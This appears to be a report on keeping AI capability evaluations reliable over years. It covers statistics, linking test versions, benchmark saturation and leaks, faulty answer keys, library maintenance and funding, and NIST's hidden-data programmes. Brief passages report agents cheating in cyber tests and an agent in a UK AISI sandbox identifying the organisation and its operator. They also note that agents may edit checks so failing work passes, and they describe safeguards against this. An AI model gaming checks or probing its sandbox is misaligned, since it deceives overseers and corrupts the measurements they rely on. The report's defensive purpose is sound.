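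Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a benchmark needs. Under his assumptions, it takes about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points, and he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. By the same formula, SMT 2025, which has 58 questions, would have the same chance of detecting a gap of about 12 points.

The paired method matters most to an office whose old staff have left. A model tested in 2026 may no longer be available in 2029. If the old team saved its result on each question, the new team can run the same questions on a new model and still make a paired comparison. With only an overall score, such as 79%, the new team has to use the wider interval of an unpaired comparison.

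### How many runs to pay for

Since repeated attempts reduce only the luck in a model's answers, Miller's rule is to stop once the variance between attempts, divided by the number of attempts *K*, is much smaller than the variance between questions. When a model's chances of success range evenly from 0 to 100%, the variance of its score shrinks to this fraction of what it is with one attempt:

$$\frac{1 + 2/K}{3}$$

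Running each task twice removes a third of the variance, running it four times removes half, and running it six times removes only five-ninths. No number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds. Four attempts seems a sensible default when the budget is tight. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, typically runs each task eight times, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

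Miller also calculates that when two models are compared on 198 questions, giving each model ten attempts per question instead of one reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By his formula, four attempts would already reduce it to 8.8, and unlimited attempts only to 6.6.

Real models don't match his assumptions exactly, so an office should measure the two variances itself. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), who maintain a library of more than 70 tests for AISI's testing framework, Inspect, describe a way to do this in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. Testers pick 100 questions at random, run a model ten times on each, and use the results to choose *K*. An office also needs repeated runs if it wants to report reliability, as the Princeton researchers recommend, regardless of how much those runs improve the precision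 of the average score.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, as a shortcut to reducing luck. Doing so changes the behaviour under test and can make the score less precise. In one of his examples, it triples the variance between questions.

### Linking an old version of a test to a new one

Eventually an office has to replace questions that have become too easy, and the old and new scores then come from different tests. Educational testers have the same problem whenever they issue a new version of an exam. They solve it by linking, which puts both versions on one scale using something they share. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), a study that applies exam methods to language models, lists two kinds of link: questions that appear in both versions and test-takers who sit both.

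Shared questions work as follows. Suppose an office tests Model P in 2026, then makes the test harder and tests Model Q in 2028. It fits the ability-and-difficulty model separately to each version, using the results of several AI models each time, and sets zero at the average difficulty of that version. P's ability comes out at 0.8 and Q's at 0.4. That means P had a 69% chance on a typical old question and Q has a 60% chance on a typical new one, so the newer model looks worse. But four questions appear in both versions:

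| Shared question | Difficulty on the 2026 scale | Difficulty on the 2028 scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −1.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.1 |

The four shared questions haven't changed, and they look easier on the 2028 scale only because the questions around them are harder. Their difficulty differs by an average of 1.1 between the two scales, so the office adds 1.1 to Q's ability, which becomes 1.5 on the 2026 scale. That puts Q 0.7 ahead of P. Q's odds of answering any given question correctly are about twice P's ($e^{0.7} \approx 2.0$), and it would have an 82% chance of answering a typical old question correctly. A real test needs many more than four shared questions, because any error in the average difference carries over to every new model's score.

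The other kind of link is easier with AI than with people, since a stored model can take both versions without getting tired or remembering the questions. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an example. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 it expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it revised another 53. It then retested 14 of the 33 old models on the new version. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed big changes to the scaffold, and some were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

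The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, but the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Anyone who combined old scores for early models with new scores for later ones would have mistaken part of that change for faster progress in AI.

Costa compared the old and new scores of seven models tested on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, the slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If the slope were 1, METR could convert all the old scores by multiplying them by the same number. At 1.206, a score that doubles on the old version rises by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Seven models are too few to estimate the slope well, and Costa's method ignores the error in the old scores. He estimates that reliably detecting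 a 10% departure from 1 would take 23 to 31 models tested on both versions, more than METR retested.

Costa recommends a fixed panel of open-weight models that testers rerun on each new version of a test. This suits a government office because no company can withdraw weights the office has already downloaded. GLM-5.2 could be used in such a panel for years. The panel still needs new models from time to time. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) draws its shared questions from those that at least one reference model answers correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. It warns that these questions measure a new model poorly once its ability falls outside the range of the reference models.

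### When the link breaks

Shared questions stop working if they leak. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that a question that circulates among candidates no longer measures what it did, which is why exam designers limit how often they use each one. Suppose the office had kept a fifth question, with a difficulty of 1.2 in 2026, and its answer had since reached the newer models' training data. Its difficulty might come out at −2.9 in 2028, a difference of 4.1. The average difference would rise from 1.1 to 1.7, and Q's chance on a typical old question would rise from 82% to 89% without any change in Q's ability.

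In this case the office could spot the problem because the other four differences are all close to 1.1. If all five questions had leaked to a similar extent, the differences would agree but the link would still be wrong. The office can check for this with a panel of older models, since models released before the leak can't have learned the answers from it.

Changes in prompts and software can also make scores hard to compare. When METR moved from its own testing software to Inspect, it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old software, perhaps because its scaffold suited them. On the new tasks, three models scored almost the same under both. METR could therefore attribute most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks and to noise. Without such a comparison, an office that changed its tasks and software together couldn't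 have separated the effects of the two changes.

The same problem affects comparisons between teams. Abbas and colleagues accept a new version of a published test if its score is within 5 points of the original. They often find larger gaps, because the original testers did not publish details such as the temperature setting. A tolerance of 5 points is reasonable for finding bugs but wider than the 3-point gap between Models A and B. Before comparing results that closely, two teams should test the same model and see whether their scores agree.

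A new grading model can shift every score even when the answers stay the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive releases and sizes of grading models on four sets of judgments. Only one step from a model to the next brought a robust improvement. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) covers five version updates of models that mark essays. Every update made the marking more or less severe, with no consistent direction, so a later team can't apply a standard correction. If the office kept the old answers, the team can run the new grader on them and measure the shift directly.

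Scores on a scale that combines several benchmarks also shift when the mix of benchmarks changes. For its DeepSeek evaluation in May 2026, CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, one of them abstract reasoning. Its GLM-5.2 scale in July used benchmarks from only the other four. That scale still included six "historical benchmarks", such as Cybench and Humanity's Last Exam, which CAISI no longer reported separately but kept for the trend. Scores can therefore be compared within each report, but not between the two. To compare them across reports, a new team would have to refit all the old results using one mix of tests.

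### The records a trend line needs

A later team can repair most of these breaks if it has the right files. The most important file is a table with one row for each attempt by a model at a question. Standard software can work directly from this table. For example, evalstats, the free tool in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), takes a spreadsheet in this form and returns margins of error. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a shared format and a public repository for such results, and uses the stored records to estimate question difficulties.

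| What to keep | What a later team can do with it |
|---|---|
| The result of every attempt at every question | Make paired comparisons, estimate difficulties and remove faulty questions from old scores |
| The exact model version and who served it, plus the weights if they are open | Tell whether the model changed, and run it again on a new version of the test |
| The prompt, scaffold, temperature and token budget | Rerun the old test, or change one setting at a time to measure its effect |
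| The grader's version and rubric, and the full answers | Mark old answers with a new grader |
| The version of each question, and who has had access to it | Choose shared questions that are unlikely to have leaked |

METR has kept the results from both versions of its test online, along with its analysis code, so outsiders can check the link between the versions. A government office can't publish private questions, but it can keep the same files internally.

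The office should also write down its rule for choosing questions. METR thinks its new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. Without a written rule, a new team can rerun the old questions but can't write more of the same kind.

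## Keeping a test suite working

A well-documented test suite still becomes less reliable over time, even if nobody changes it, because models improve, questions leak and the software it runs on changes. A crash is less of a problem because somebody will notice it, but more often the test runs normally and gives a misleading score.

### Questions that become too easy or leak

A benchmark can become too easy for leading models within a year. Their pass rate on the 731 public programming tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

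Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, $s_1$ and $s_5$, with the standard error of that gap:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores is tiny compared with its standard error, and a benchmark counts as highly saturated from 0.7 upwards. The researchers calculate the standard error as if a benchmark of *n* questions had only $\sqrt{n}$, to keep very large benchmarks from looking too precise. For example, if the best model scores 92% on a 400-question benchmark, the index is 0.95 when the fifth-best scores 90% and 0.29 when it scores 80%.

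An office could calculate this in a spreadsheet whenever a new model comes out. It should watch the trend rather than rely on a fixed cut-off, because about four in five benchmarks moved into a different band when the researchers changed how they adjusted for size, though the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two, though that trend alone could be due to chance. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Hiding the test data made no visible difference. This is weak evidence, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, and hidden test sets are mainly meant to prevent leaks.

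SWE-Bench Verified is a well-documented case of a leaked benchmark. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model the description of a real software bug, and hidden tests check the model's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered. For some tasks, each of the three reproduced the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem description. Gemini needed only a task's ID to do so.

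### Answer keys that are wrong

The same OpenAI audit found that many of the hidden tests were faulty. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%). One test called a function by a name that did not appear in the task description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Three experts had reviewed every task in 2024, before it entered the benchmark, but missed these faults.

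A model that can't pass those 82 tasks on merit can honestly score at most about 84%. The leading models had already reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't require, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. The two kinds of decay can therefore hide each other, because a model that has seen the answers can pass a broken test.

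OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-Bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An office that had followed OpenAI's advice would have had to replace its main coding test twice.

Other benchmarks have similar problems. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI auditor on 168 benchmarks and found critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. When they removed the problem tasks, average performance on SWE-Bench Verified rose by 9.9% and some models' rankings changed. Older question-and-answer tests also have errors. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, cite a review of MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, that found errors in 57% of the virology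 questions it analysed. An office that used those questions to judge biological risk would have scored models against a faulty answer key.

### Software and test environments that change

Most tests depend on software that other people maintain. Inspect Evals, a shared library of ready-made tests used by AISI, CAISI and METR, depends on tools from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. When Hugging Face's software moved to version 4.0.0, some of the tests stopped working, according to Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that then ran the library. Other updates can change a test's behaviour without anyone noticing. An office can freeze the version of every component, but two tests in the same package may need different versions of the same component.

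Testers also reach closed models through an interface that the developer controls. The developer may withdraw a model, as METR found when it wanted to retest old ones in January 2026. It may also change a default setting, and even a small difference like this can affect results. Abbas and colleagues, who maintained Inspect Evals, found mismatches with published scores that came partly from unstated endpoints, the addresses through which testers reach a model.

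Scoring can also fail without anyone noticing. Users of Inspect Evals reported badly configured tools and undetected cheating, neither of which stops a test from finishing and printing a score. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 12 problems in ScienceAgentBench that its creators confirmed, including errors that made tasks impossible to solve, which anyone who saw only the scores would have blamed on the models.

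Finally, a stronger model may be able to get around the sandbox, the closed-off computer environment where agents work during a test. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the organisation by name and inferred who a human operator was, despite initial countermeasures. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident it reported in August 2026 and resumed most testing by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

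### Inspect Evals and its funding

Inspect Evals began in 2024 as a set of examples for AISI's Inspect framework. AISI built it with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. That November, Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* invited anyone to contribute tests, and by September 2025 the library had more than 90. CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the library's version. Testers also run the library's benchmarks before a testing exercise to confirm that they have set up a new model correctly. A fault in the library can therefore affect several governments' tests at once.

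For each new evaluation, the maintainers followed AISI's 2024 Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard. It requires contributors to write a unit test (a small program that checks one piece of code) for every custom tool and scorer. It also requires tests to confirm that any data loaded from outside is still available. A second person then ran the whole evaluation, and someone read the logs to make sure that a leading model or a human could complete the tasks.

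If running a full benchmark cost too much, contributors could use a random sample, limited to $100 or 10–20% of the data, to check that a new test came within 5 points of the published score. Samples this small are poorly suited to checking a 5-point tolerance. If a model scores 70% on a 500-question benchmark, a check on 100 of the questions would fall outside the tolerance about a quarter of the time even if the new code were perfect. It would also pass about a third of copies with a fault that lowers the score by 7 points. An office that wants to publish close comparisons has to pay for the full run.

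Arcadia Impact had managed the library under contract to AISI since January 2025. By that autumn it had delivered work worth about £110,000, some of it on related projects, and had often paid contractors out of its own budget. It had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff and asked AISI to fund 3.0. The new contract, for September to November, was worth £53,000 and funded the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. Arcadia Impact blamed the shortfall on budget constraints and a new requirement to include 20% VAT in the price.

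The library's maintainers had promised users a first response to proposed code changes and bug reports within three days, and follow-ups on code changes within 24 hours. Arcadia Impact calculated from past data that it needed at least 68 hours of engineers' time to meet these targets more than 80% of the time, but it expected to have fewer than 45. The appeal does not give the period these hours cover. The estimate left out growing demand and urgent requests, some of which needed an answer within about a day.

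Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a website for charitable funding, and private donors gave the full amount. This raised the three-month budget to £90,000, enough for about three staff. Two of the donors, the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, wrote that a larger funder should take over. At that rate the library would cost £360,000 a year, about half of one percent of AISI's budget, but the contract came from a single AISI team and lasted only three months.

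The library also kept some of AISI's know-how in use. Arcadia Impact's new technical lead had been a founding member of AISI and a research engineer there for 20 months.

The library kept growing, a problem the donations didn't solve. By May 2026 it had more than 120 tests, and the maintainers had concluded that keeping them all in one package was "not sustainable", according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. On May 8 they stopped accepting code for new tests. Contributors now keep new tests in their own repositories and submit a short file that adds each one to a register.

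With the register, updating one test can't break another. But most quality checks now only inform users, and failing one no longer keeps a test out, so an office that takes a test from the register has to check more of it itself. In 2025 users had already complained that they were repeating each other's checks because they didn't trust the code.

The maintainers then restricted contributions further. In May they still welcomed bug fixes from anyone, but by the November 23 release described in UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), they accepted code only from contributors they had approved in advance. Everyone else can report a problem and upload logs that demonstrate it. The maintainer is now Generality Labs, a London non-profit, and the release page lists no funder. Private donors have also supported work on the Inspect tools themselves. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software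 to inspect*, a programmer asks for "another 10k for the next month" while looking for long-term funding.

Arcadia Impact has about three full-time staff for just over 90 tests, or roughly one person for every 30. An office can use that ratio as a rough guide when budgeting. At that rate, AISI's suite for cyber misuse, which had more than 80 automated evaluations in 2025, would need almost three people. The real number could be higher or lower, because private tests attract fewer outside requests but hacking tasks have more complicated environments.

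### A maintenance cycle

An office can catch most of this decay if it checks each test on a schedule. Every test needs a named owner and a deputy. The deputy should do every second scheduled run without help, because otherwise nobody will know whether a second person can operate the test until the owner has left. The schedule itself could look like this:

| When | What staff do | What it catches |
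|---|---|---|
| Every night | Run the code tests with a fake model that gives fixed answers | Crashes and broken dependencies |
| After every software update | Score a stored set of right and wrong answers again | Changes and faults in scoring |
| Every three months | Run the whole test on a reference model | Changes in prompts, tools or the environment |
| With each leading model | Calculate the saturation index and read a sample of transcripts | Saturation, cheating and signs of a leak |
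| Once a year | Decide whether to keep, repair or retire the test | Tests that no longer answer a useful question |

The first row follows the practice of Inspect Evals. According to the library's *Technical Contribution Guide*, its unit tests use a fake model, and slower tests run every night. The stored answers in the second row should include a correct one that solves the task in an unusual way and a wrong one that looks finished. These answers would have exposed the test that required a particular function name.

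The reference model can come from the same panel of open-weight models that links old and new versions of a test. Its weights don't change, so any shift in its score larger than chance would produce must come from the test or the set-up. On a 500-question test with questions of evenly spread difficulty, chance can easily make two runs differ by 5 points with one attempt per question, or about 2.5 points with four. To save money, the office could use optstop, a free tool from UK AISI that stops a run once the estimate is precise or stable enough. Before each stronger model arrives, staff should also test whether it can break out of the sandbox. AISI has published a benchmark for this, SandboxEscapeBench.

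Anyone who uses the test should be able to report an error, and should attach the log. The owner then fixes the error and works out which published scores it affected. Inspect Evals raises a task's version number whenever a change could affect its results or how people run it. San Joaquin and colleagues want anyone who cites a score to put the version number next to the benchmark's name.

Besides saturation, contamination and wrong answers, their paper lists these reasons to retire a benchmark: unbalanced data, tasks that no longer matter, assumptions that no longer hold, and words or labels whose meaning has shifted. If the data are so unbalanced that 95% of the cases in an anomaly detection test are normal, a model can score 95% by never raising an alarm. An office may be able to fix unbalanced data or leaked questions by changing part of the test, but it usually has to retire a test whose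 task no longer matters.

San Joaquin and colleagues divide benchmark retirement into assessment, a written report and notification. The report gives the reason, the date, the replacement and instructions for reading old scores. Developers can appeal. A government office can also retire a benchmark that it doesn't own. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a university group has run out of money to maintain a test of whether models can help make controlled chemicals, and nobody answers a safety institute's request to withdraw it. The institute waits a set period, then adds the test to a public list of retired benchmarks. The paper proposes that the EU AI Office keep such a list for tests of dangerous capabilities.

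The paper sets no thresholds for retiring a test, so each office has to choose its own. An office might retire a test when the saturation index stays above 0.9 for three leading models in a row, or when more than a tenth of the tasks are faulty and nobody can repair them within three months. Setting the thresholds in advance matters because the people who built a test tend to defend it, and because dropping a test interrupts a trend line.

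Saturation alone isn't always a good reason to retire a test. Akhtar and colleagues point out that scores near the ceiling of a valid test may mean that models have mastered the task, which is an important finding if the task is a dangerous skill. The test can also still measure weaker models, including open-weight ones. An office could stop using it to rank the leading models but maintain it for testing the others.

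### What AI coding agents can take over

AI agents have made it much cheaper to look for faults in benchmarks. BenchGuard, built by Tu and colleagues, uses language models to check parts of a benchmark, such as the task description and scoring code, against one another. It audited 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for less than $15. On a 50-task set that experts had already checked, it found 83.3% of the problems they had identified, as well as defects that human reviewers had missed.

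OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro compared agents with people more directly. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decisions, marking 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and marked 249 as broken. The engineers' count could still be too low, because they didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

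The agents were worst at spotting tests that are too weak. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. This is probably because a reviewer can spot an overly strict test when good solutions fail it, but has to imagine a wrong answer that would pass to spot a weak one. Models have improved since these audits and may have narrowed the gap, but an office should check that on its own tests before it relies on agents.

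Agents can also repair tests, for example by updating one for a new version of a library. The maintainers of Inspect Evals encourage this, but a human must review and test all the code before submitting it. The maintainers ask agents to list anything they are unsure about in a separate file, so the reviewer knows where to look first. For new entries in the register, Inspect Evals uses Claude Code to check whether a test runs, matches its description and is secure. A failed check blocks the entry unless a maintainer overrules it.

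This saves less labour than the low price of an audit suggests, because people still have to review the results. Reviewing other people's code was already a large part of Arcadia Impact's growing workload in 2025. Agents let contributors produce more code, which adds to the reviewing unless agents also do some of it. The maintainers haven't said whether this is why they closed the library to outside code.

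Some decisions should stay with staff. An agent can check that a scorer follows its rubric, but it can't detect that a purchasing agency needs to measure something else unless someone has written that down. A private test stops being private if staff send it to a developer's model without strict limits on what the developer may keep. Running an open-weight model on the office's own servers avoids that problem, though the model may be worse at auditing.

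An agent may also make a failing check pass by changing the check itself. Models already cheat in AISI's cyber tests, and maintenance tasks offer similar shortcuts. The office can limit the damage by denying the agent write access to the stored right and wrong answers, and by requiring the test's owner to approve every change to a scorer or answer key.

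## Long-running government tests on hidden data

An office that keeps a test private has to protect it for longer than most of its staff stay in their jobs. Since the early 1990s, NIST has run tests on data it withholds from developers, and in 2026 it started a programme of this kind for AI models.

A hidden test set is test data that an agency keeps from developers so that nobody can train a model on it. In a standing programme, the agency publishes the scoring rules, applies them equally to every system that developers submit, and replaces the data from time to time. Nobody has to design a new evaluation for each system, so the work can continue when staff change between rounds.

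Agencies protect the data in two ways. They can run developers' software on their own machines, so that developers see neither the questions nor the answers. NIST offered to do this in 2019 for programs that spot activities in video, such as a person opening a car trunk. Agencies can also send out the questions and keep only the answers secret, which suits systems that developers can't or won't hand over.

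### NIST's programme for AI models

NIST (2026) set out its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in a road map dated July 24. The Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the programme, separately from CAISI, and testing was due to begin in August.

Entry is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules. Developers can submit models, and other organisations can submit a dataset with a task to perform on it. An organisation that provides data learns how well leading models handle its problem without running a test itself. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the results of every submitted system go online with the name of the organisation that submitted it. A developer therefore can't hide a bad score after entering, and some may stay away for that reason.

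The data stay hidden even after a test. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

The first three tests are for vision-language models, which take in images and text together. The quantum test gives a model part of a measurement from a quantum dot, a tiny structure that traps single electrons. The model outputs the probabilities that the image shows no dot, one dot or two. The genomics test provides an image of DNA sequencing data and a list of supposed genetic variants, and the model determines whether the whole list is correct. The public safety test uses three frames from a scripted video, and the model determines whether they show an emergency.

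By mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* covered one model, which NIST calls only "Example Model 1". It is an open model from autumn 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tests:

| Test | Size | Model's score (95% interval) | Score without looking at the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 images | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | At most 0.22 |
| Genomics | 10,000 images | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) | 0.50 |
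| Public safety | 3,000 sets of three frames | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) | 1.00 |

The last column follows from NIST's formulas. The quantum score is the average squared error over the three probabilities. A model that always gives each state a probability of one third has an error of at most $(4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9)/3 \approx 0.22$. The genomics score is the average of two error rates. A model that always gives the same answer has one error rate of 1 and the other of 0, so it scores 0.5. The example model did worse on both tests than a model that gives these fixed answers without using the images.

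It did much better on public safety, but that score needs some unpacking. In the test specification, NIST (2026) makes a false alarm 20 times as costly as a missed event and assumes that events occur 1% of the time. The score is then

$$C = P_{\text{miss}} + \frac{20 \times 0.99}{0.01}\,P_{\text{false alarm}} = P_{\text{miss}} + 1980\,P_{\text{false alarm}}$$

One false alarm in 3,000 sets would add at least 0.66 to the score, so the example model must have raised none and missed about 7% of the events. A model that caught every event but raised two false alarms would score at least 1.3, which is worse than always answering no. This weighting is strange for emergencies and may be a mistake. Outsiders can question it because NIST published the formula.

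These results show that the scoring works from end to end, but not yet that developers will enter. NIST plans four phases, beginning with "a very limited number" of extra tests and models and eventually reaching hundreds of tests. The road map gives no dates for the phases, which depend on capacity and on how many organisations take part. NIST also warns that scores on so few tasks may not carry over to new data or tasks.

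### How two older programmes lasted

The same division runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly test of search technology. In 1990 and 1991 Charles Wayne of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked Donna Harman of NIST to help build a large test collection. Harman built it with DARPA's money and suggested opening it to everyone and holding a workshop to compare results. The first TREC in 1992 used about 750,000 documents, according to Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*. The largest collection in common use before then had about 12,000.

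TREC is still running. The 2025 round had ten tasks, called tracks, and 73 participating groups from 23 countries, mostly universities and research institutes (Soboroff and Awad, 2026, *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*).

TREC keeps the answers secret by creating them only after the systems have run. In the classic version, NIST sends out documents and search topics, and each group returns a ranked list of documents for each topic. NIST pools the top results from the different groups, and its assessors mark each document in the pool as relevant or not. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. NIST then releases the finished collection to researchers and starts again with new topics.

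Pooling could be unfair to a system that finds relevant documents that no other system found. Soboroff and Awad describe how a researcher checked this by rescoring each system in the 1996 round without the relevant documents that it alone had contributed. Including those documents raised a system's score by only 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most, so the collection could be used to score later systems fairly even though they had not contributed to it. Pooling failed in 2005, when the pools had become too small for the number of documents.

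Most of the assessors are retired intelligence analysts, whom NIST staff train for each track. They often disagree about what is relevant, and even one person's judgment changes over time. But the comparison between systems stays stable when the judgments change, so NIST can replace its assessors without throwing away its comparisons.

NIST has run face recognition tests for almost as long. It held the first of its vendor tests in 2000 and further rounds in 2002 and 2006, and since 2017 developers have been able to enter at any time of year. They send NIST compiled software, which NIST runs on photographs the developers never see. For a 2019 report on differences between demographic groups, NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs.

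A fixed annual cycle helped TREC survive. The call for its 2027 round set a September deadline for proposals, with decisions in October and a conference in November of the following year (TREC, 2026). Each track must reapply every year, so a track ends if its organisers lose interest. Newcomers can learn the routine from a written guide to the programme's jargon and customs.

Funding has also been fairly steady. Rowe and colleagues put TREC's cost at $29 million from 1991 to 2009, in 2009 dollars. The yearly figure varied widely at first, falling from $2.1 million in 1996 to $61,000 in 1997, but from 1998 it stayed between $1.5 million and $2.2 million. The Department of Defense co-sponsors the programme. Rowe and colleagues estimate that each dollar produced benefits worth $3.35 to $5.07 for researchers. NIST commissioned the study, and the estimate relies on what researchers who used TREC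 said it was worth to them, so it is better evidence that users valued the programme than of the exact return.

Outside participants do much of the work. Volunteers coordinate the tracks, and the programme committee has members from government, industry and academia. Every proposal for 2027 must include a plan for marking the results without NIST's resources, so a track could still go ahead if NIST lost some of its assessors.

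A narrow task may be the main reason these programmes last. People still want a search engine to find the right documents, and a face recognition program still has to decide whether two photographs show the same person, so new staff don't have to work out again what the test is for. But a programme can last and still lose influence in its field. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told Rowe and colleagues that TREC's influence on web search weakened from the early 2000s, when its document sets fell behind those of the search companies.

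General-purpose AI most clearly lacks a single narrow task to test. A chatbot can write code, give medical advice and plan a trip, and no single score covers all three. AITE avoids this problem by testing one narrow task at a time, but its results provide little information about a model's general abilities. TREC has begun to face the same difficulty in tracks where systems write their answers. No assessor has marked those answers in advance, and TREC still considers scoring them automatically a research topic.

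A yearly cycle also suits AI poorly because developers release models whenever they are ready. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and a programme that tested every November would have reported on it after several newer models had appeared. AITE instead takes models in the order they arrive. Outside participants are available, but the strongest models come from a few companies that have less to gain from a NIST score than a university group does. An AI testing programme could still have a stable budget, and TREC's budget was small.

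### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check hidden questions. OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-Bench Verified because they could see its tasks and tests. With AITE's genomics test, an outsider can see that the example model did worse than giving the same answer every time, but not why. The model may have misread the images, the prompt may have been unclear, or some labels may be wrong. NIST (2026) drew the labels from accurate sequencing confirmed by experts, and an expert then spot-checked the data. These checks are reassuring, but outsiders can't repeat them.

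An office could let a few outside experts inspect a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate they find. It could also release each set of questions once a new one replaces it, as TREC does with its collections. The rules don't need to be secret. AITE publishes the task, size and scoring formula of every test. By contrast, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has withheld key documents about its wider voluntary framework, despite an agreement with the nonprofit that had sued for them.

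Test questions are harder to keep hidden when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the office has to send them there. The developer doesn't receive the correct answers, but its engineers could work them out or train the model on similar material. If the office can't run an open-weight model on its own servers, it can hire an outside host. CDO Magazine (2026) reported that NIST was looking for such hosts for CAISI in March 2026 and required them not to retain data from test runs.

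Remedies for closed models are less mature. In the same month, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing on data its owners keep private. The aim is to test a model when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential. Until that works at scale, an office mostly has to rely on a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions, and may be unable to tell whether the developer complies.

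Hidden data also become less useful over time, and replacing them costs money. TREC's video search task used one collection from 2016 to 2018, another from 2019 to 2021 and a third from 2022. Alongside new queries, it repeated a fixed set from 2022 to 2025 to track trends, according to NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 2025*. The cost of a replacement depends on who has to check it. For the 641 quantum images, NIST (2026) had four specialists independently inspect all the labelled diagrams, and it would need similar specialists to approve a new set.

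Finally, only a few people can know what is in a secret test. Each AITE test has one or more named "task champions". The quantum test has four, but the genomics and public safety tests have one each. If one of those two people left, NIST would still have the images, the labels and a short public specification, but it might have nobody who remembered why a difficult image got its label. Adding custodians makes a test less dependent on one person but increases the risk of a leak. Two per test seems a sensible minimum, along with a sealed copy of the data elsewhere, a log of who opens it, and written instructions for making more questions of the same kind.

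### Testing again after release

A test result describes the version that the office tested, and developers keep changing their models after release. CAISI's agreements with developers allow it to test models before and after deployment, but it is much less clear when an office should test a deployed model. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 87 papers and three workshops that CAISI held in 2025, lists as open questions how often to retest a deployed system, what should trigger a new test and when to stop. One workshop participant remarked that outside evaluations are often one-off events. Four of the report's eight authors had left NIST by the time it came out in March.

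Three kinds of event seem to justify testing again. The first is an update to the model, its instructions or its safeguards. Developers don't always announce updates, so a regulator needs either a right to be told or a regular check of its own. The second is a new use. If a hospital starts using a note-summarising tool to suggest drug doses, the model is the same, but the old test didn't cover doses. The third is an incident, after which testers should try to reproduce the failure and check whether other systems built on the same model share it.

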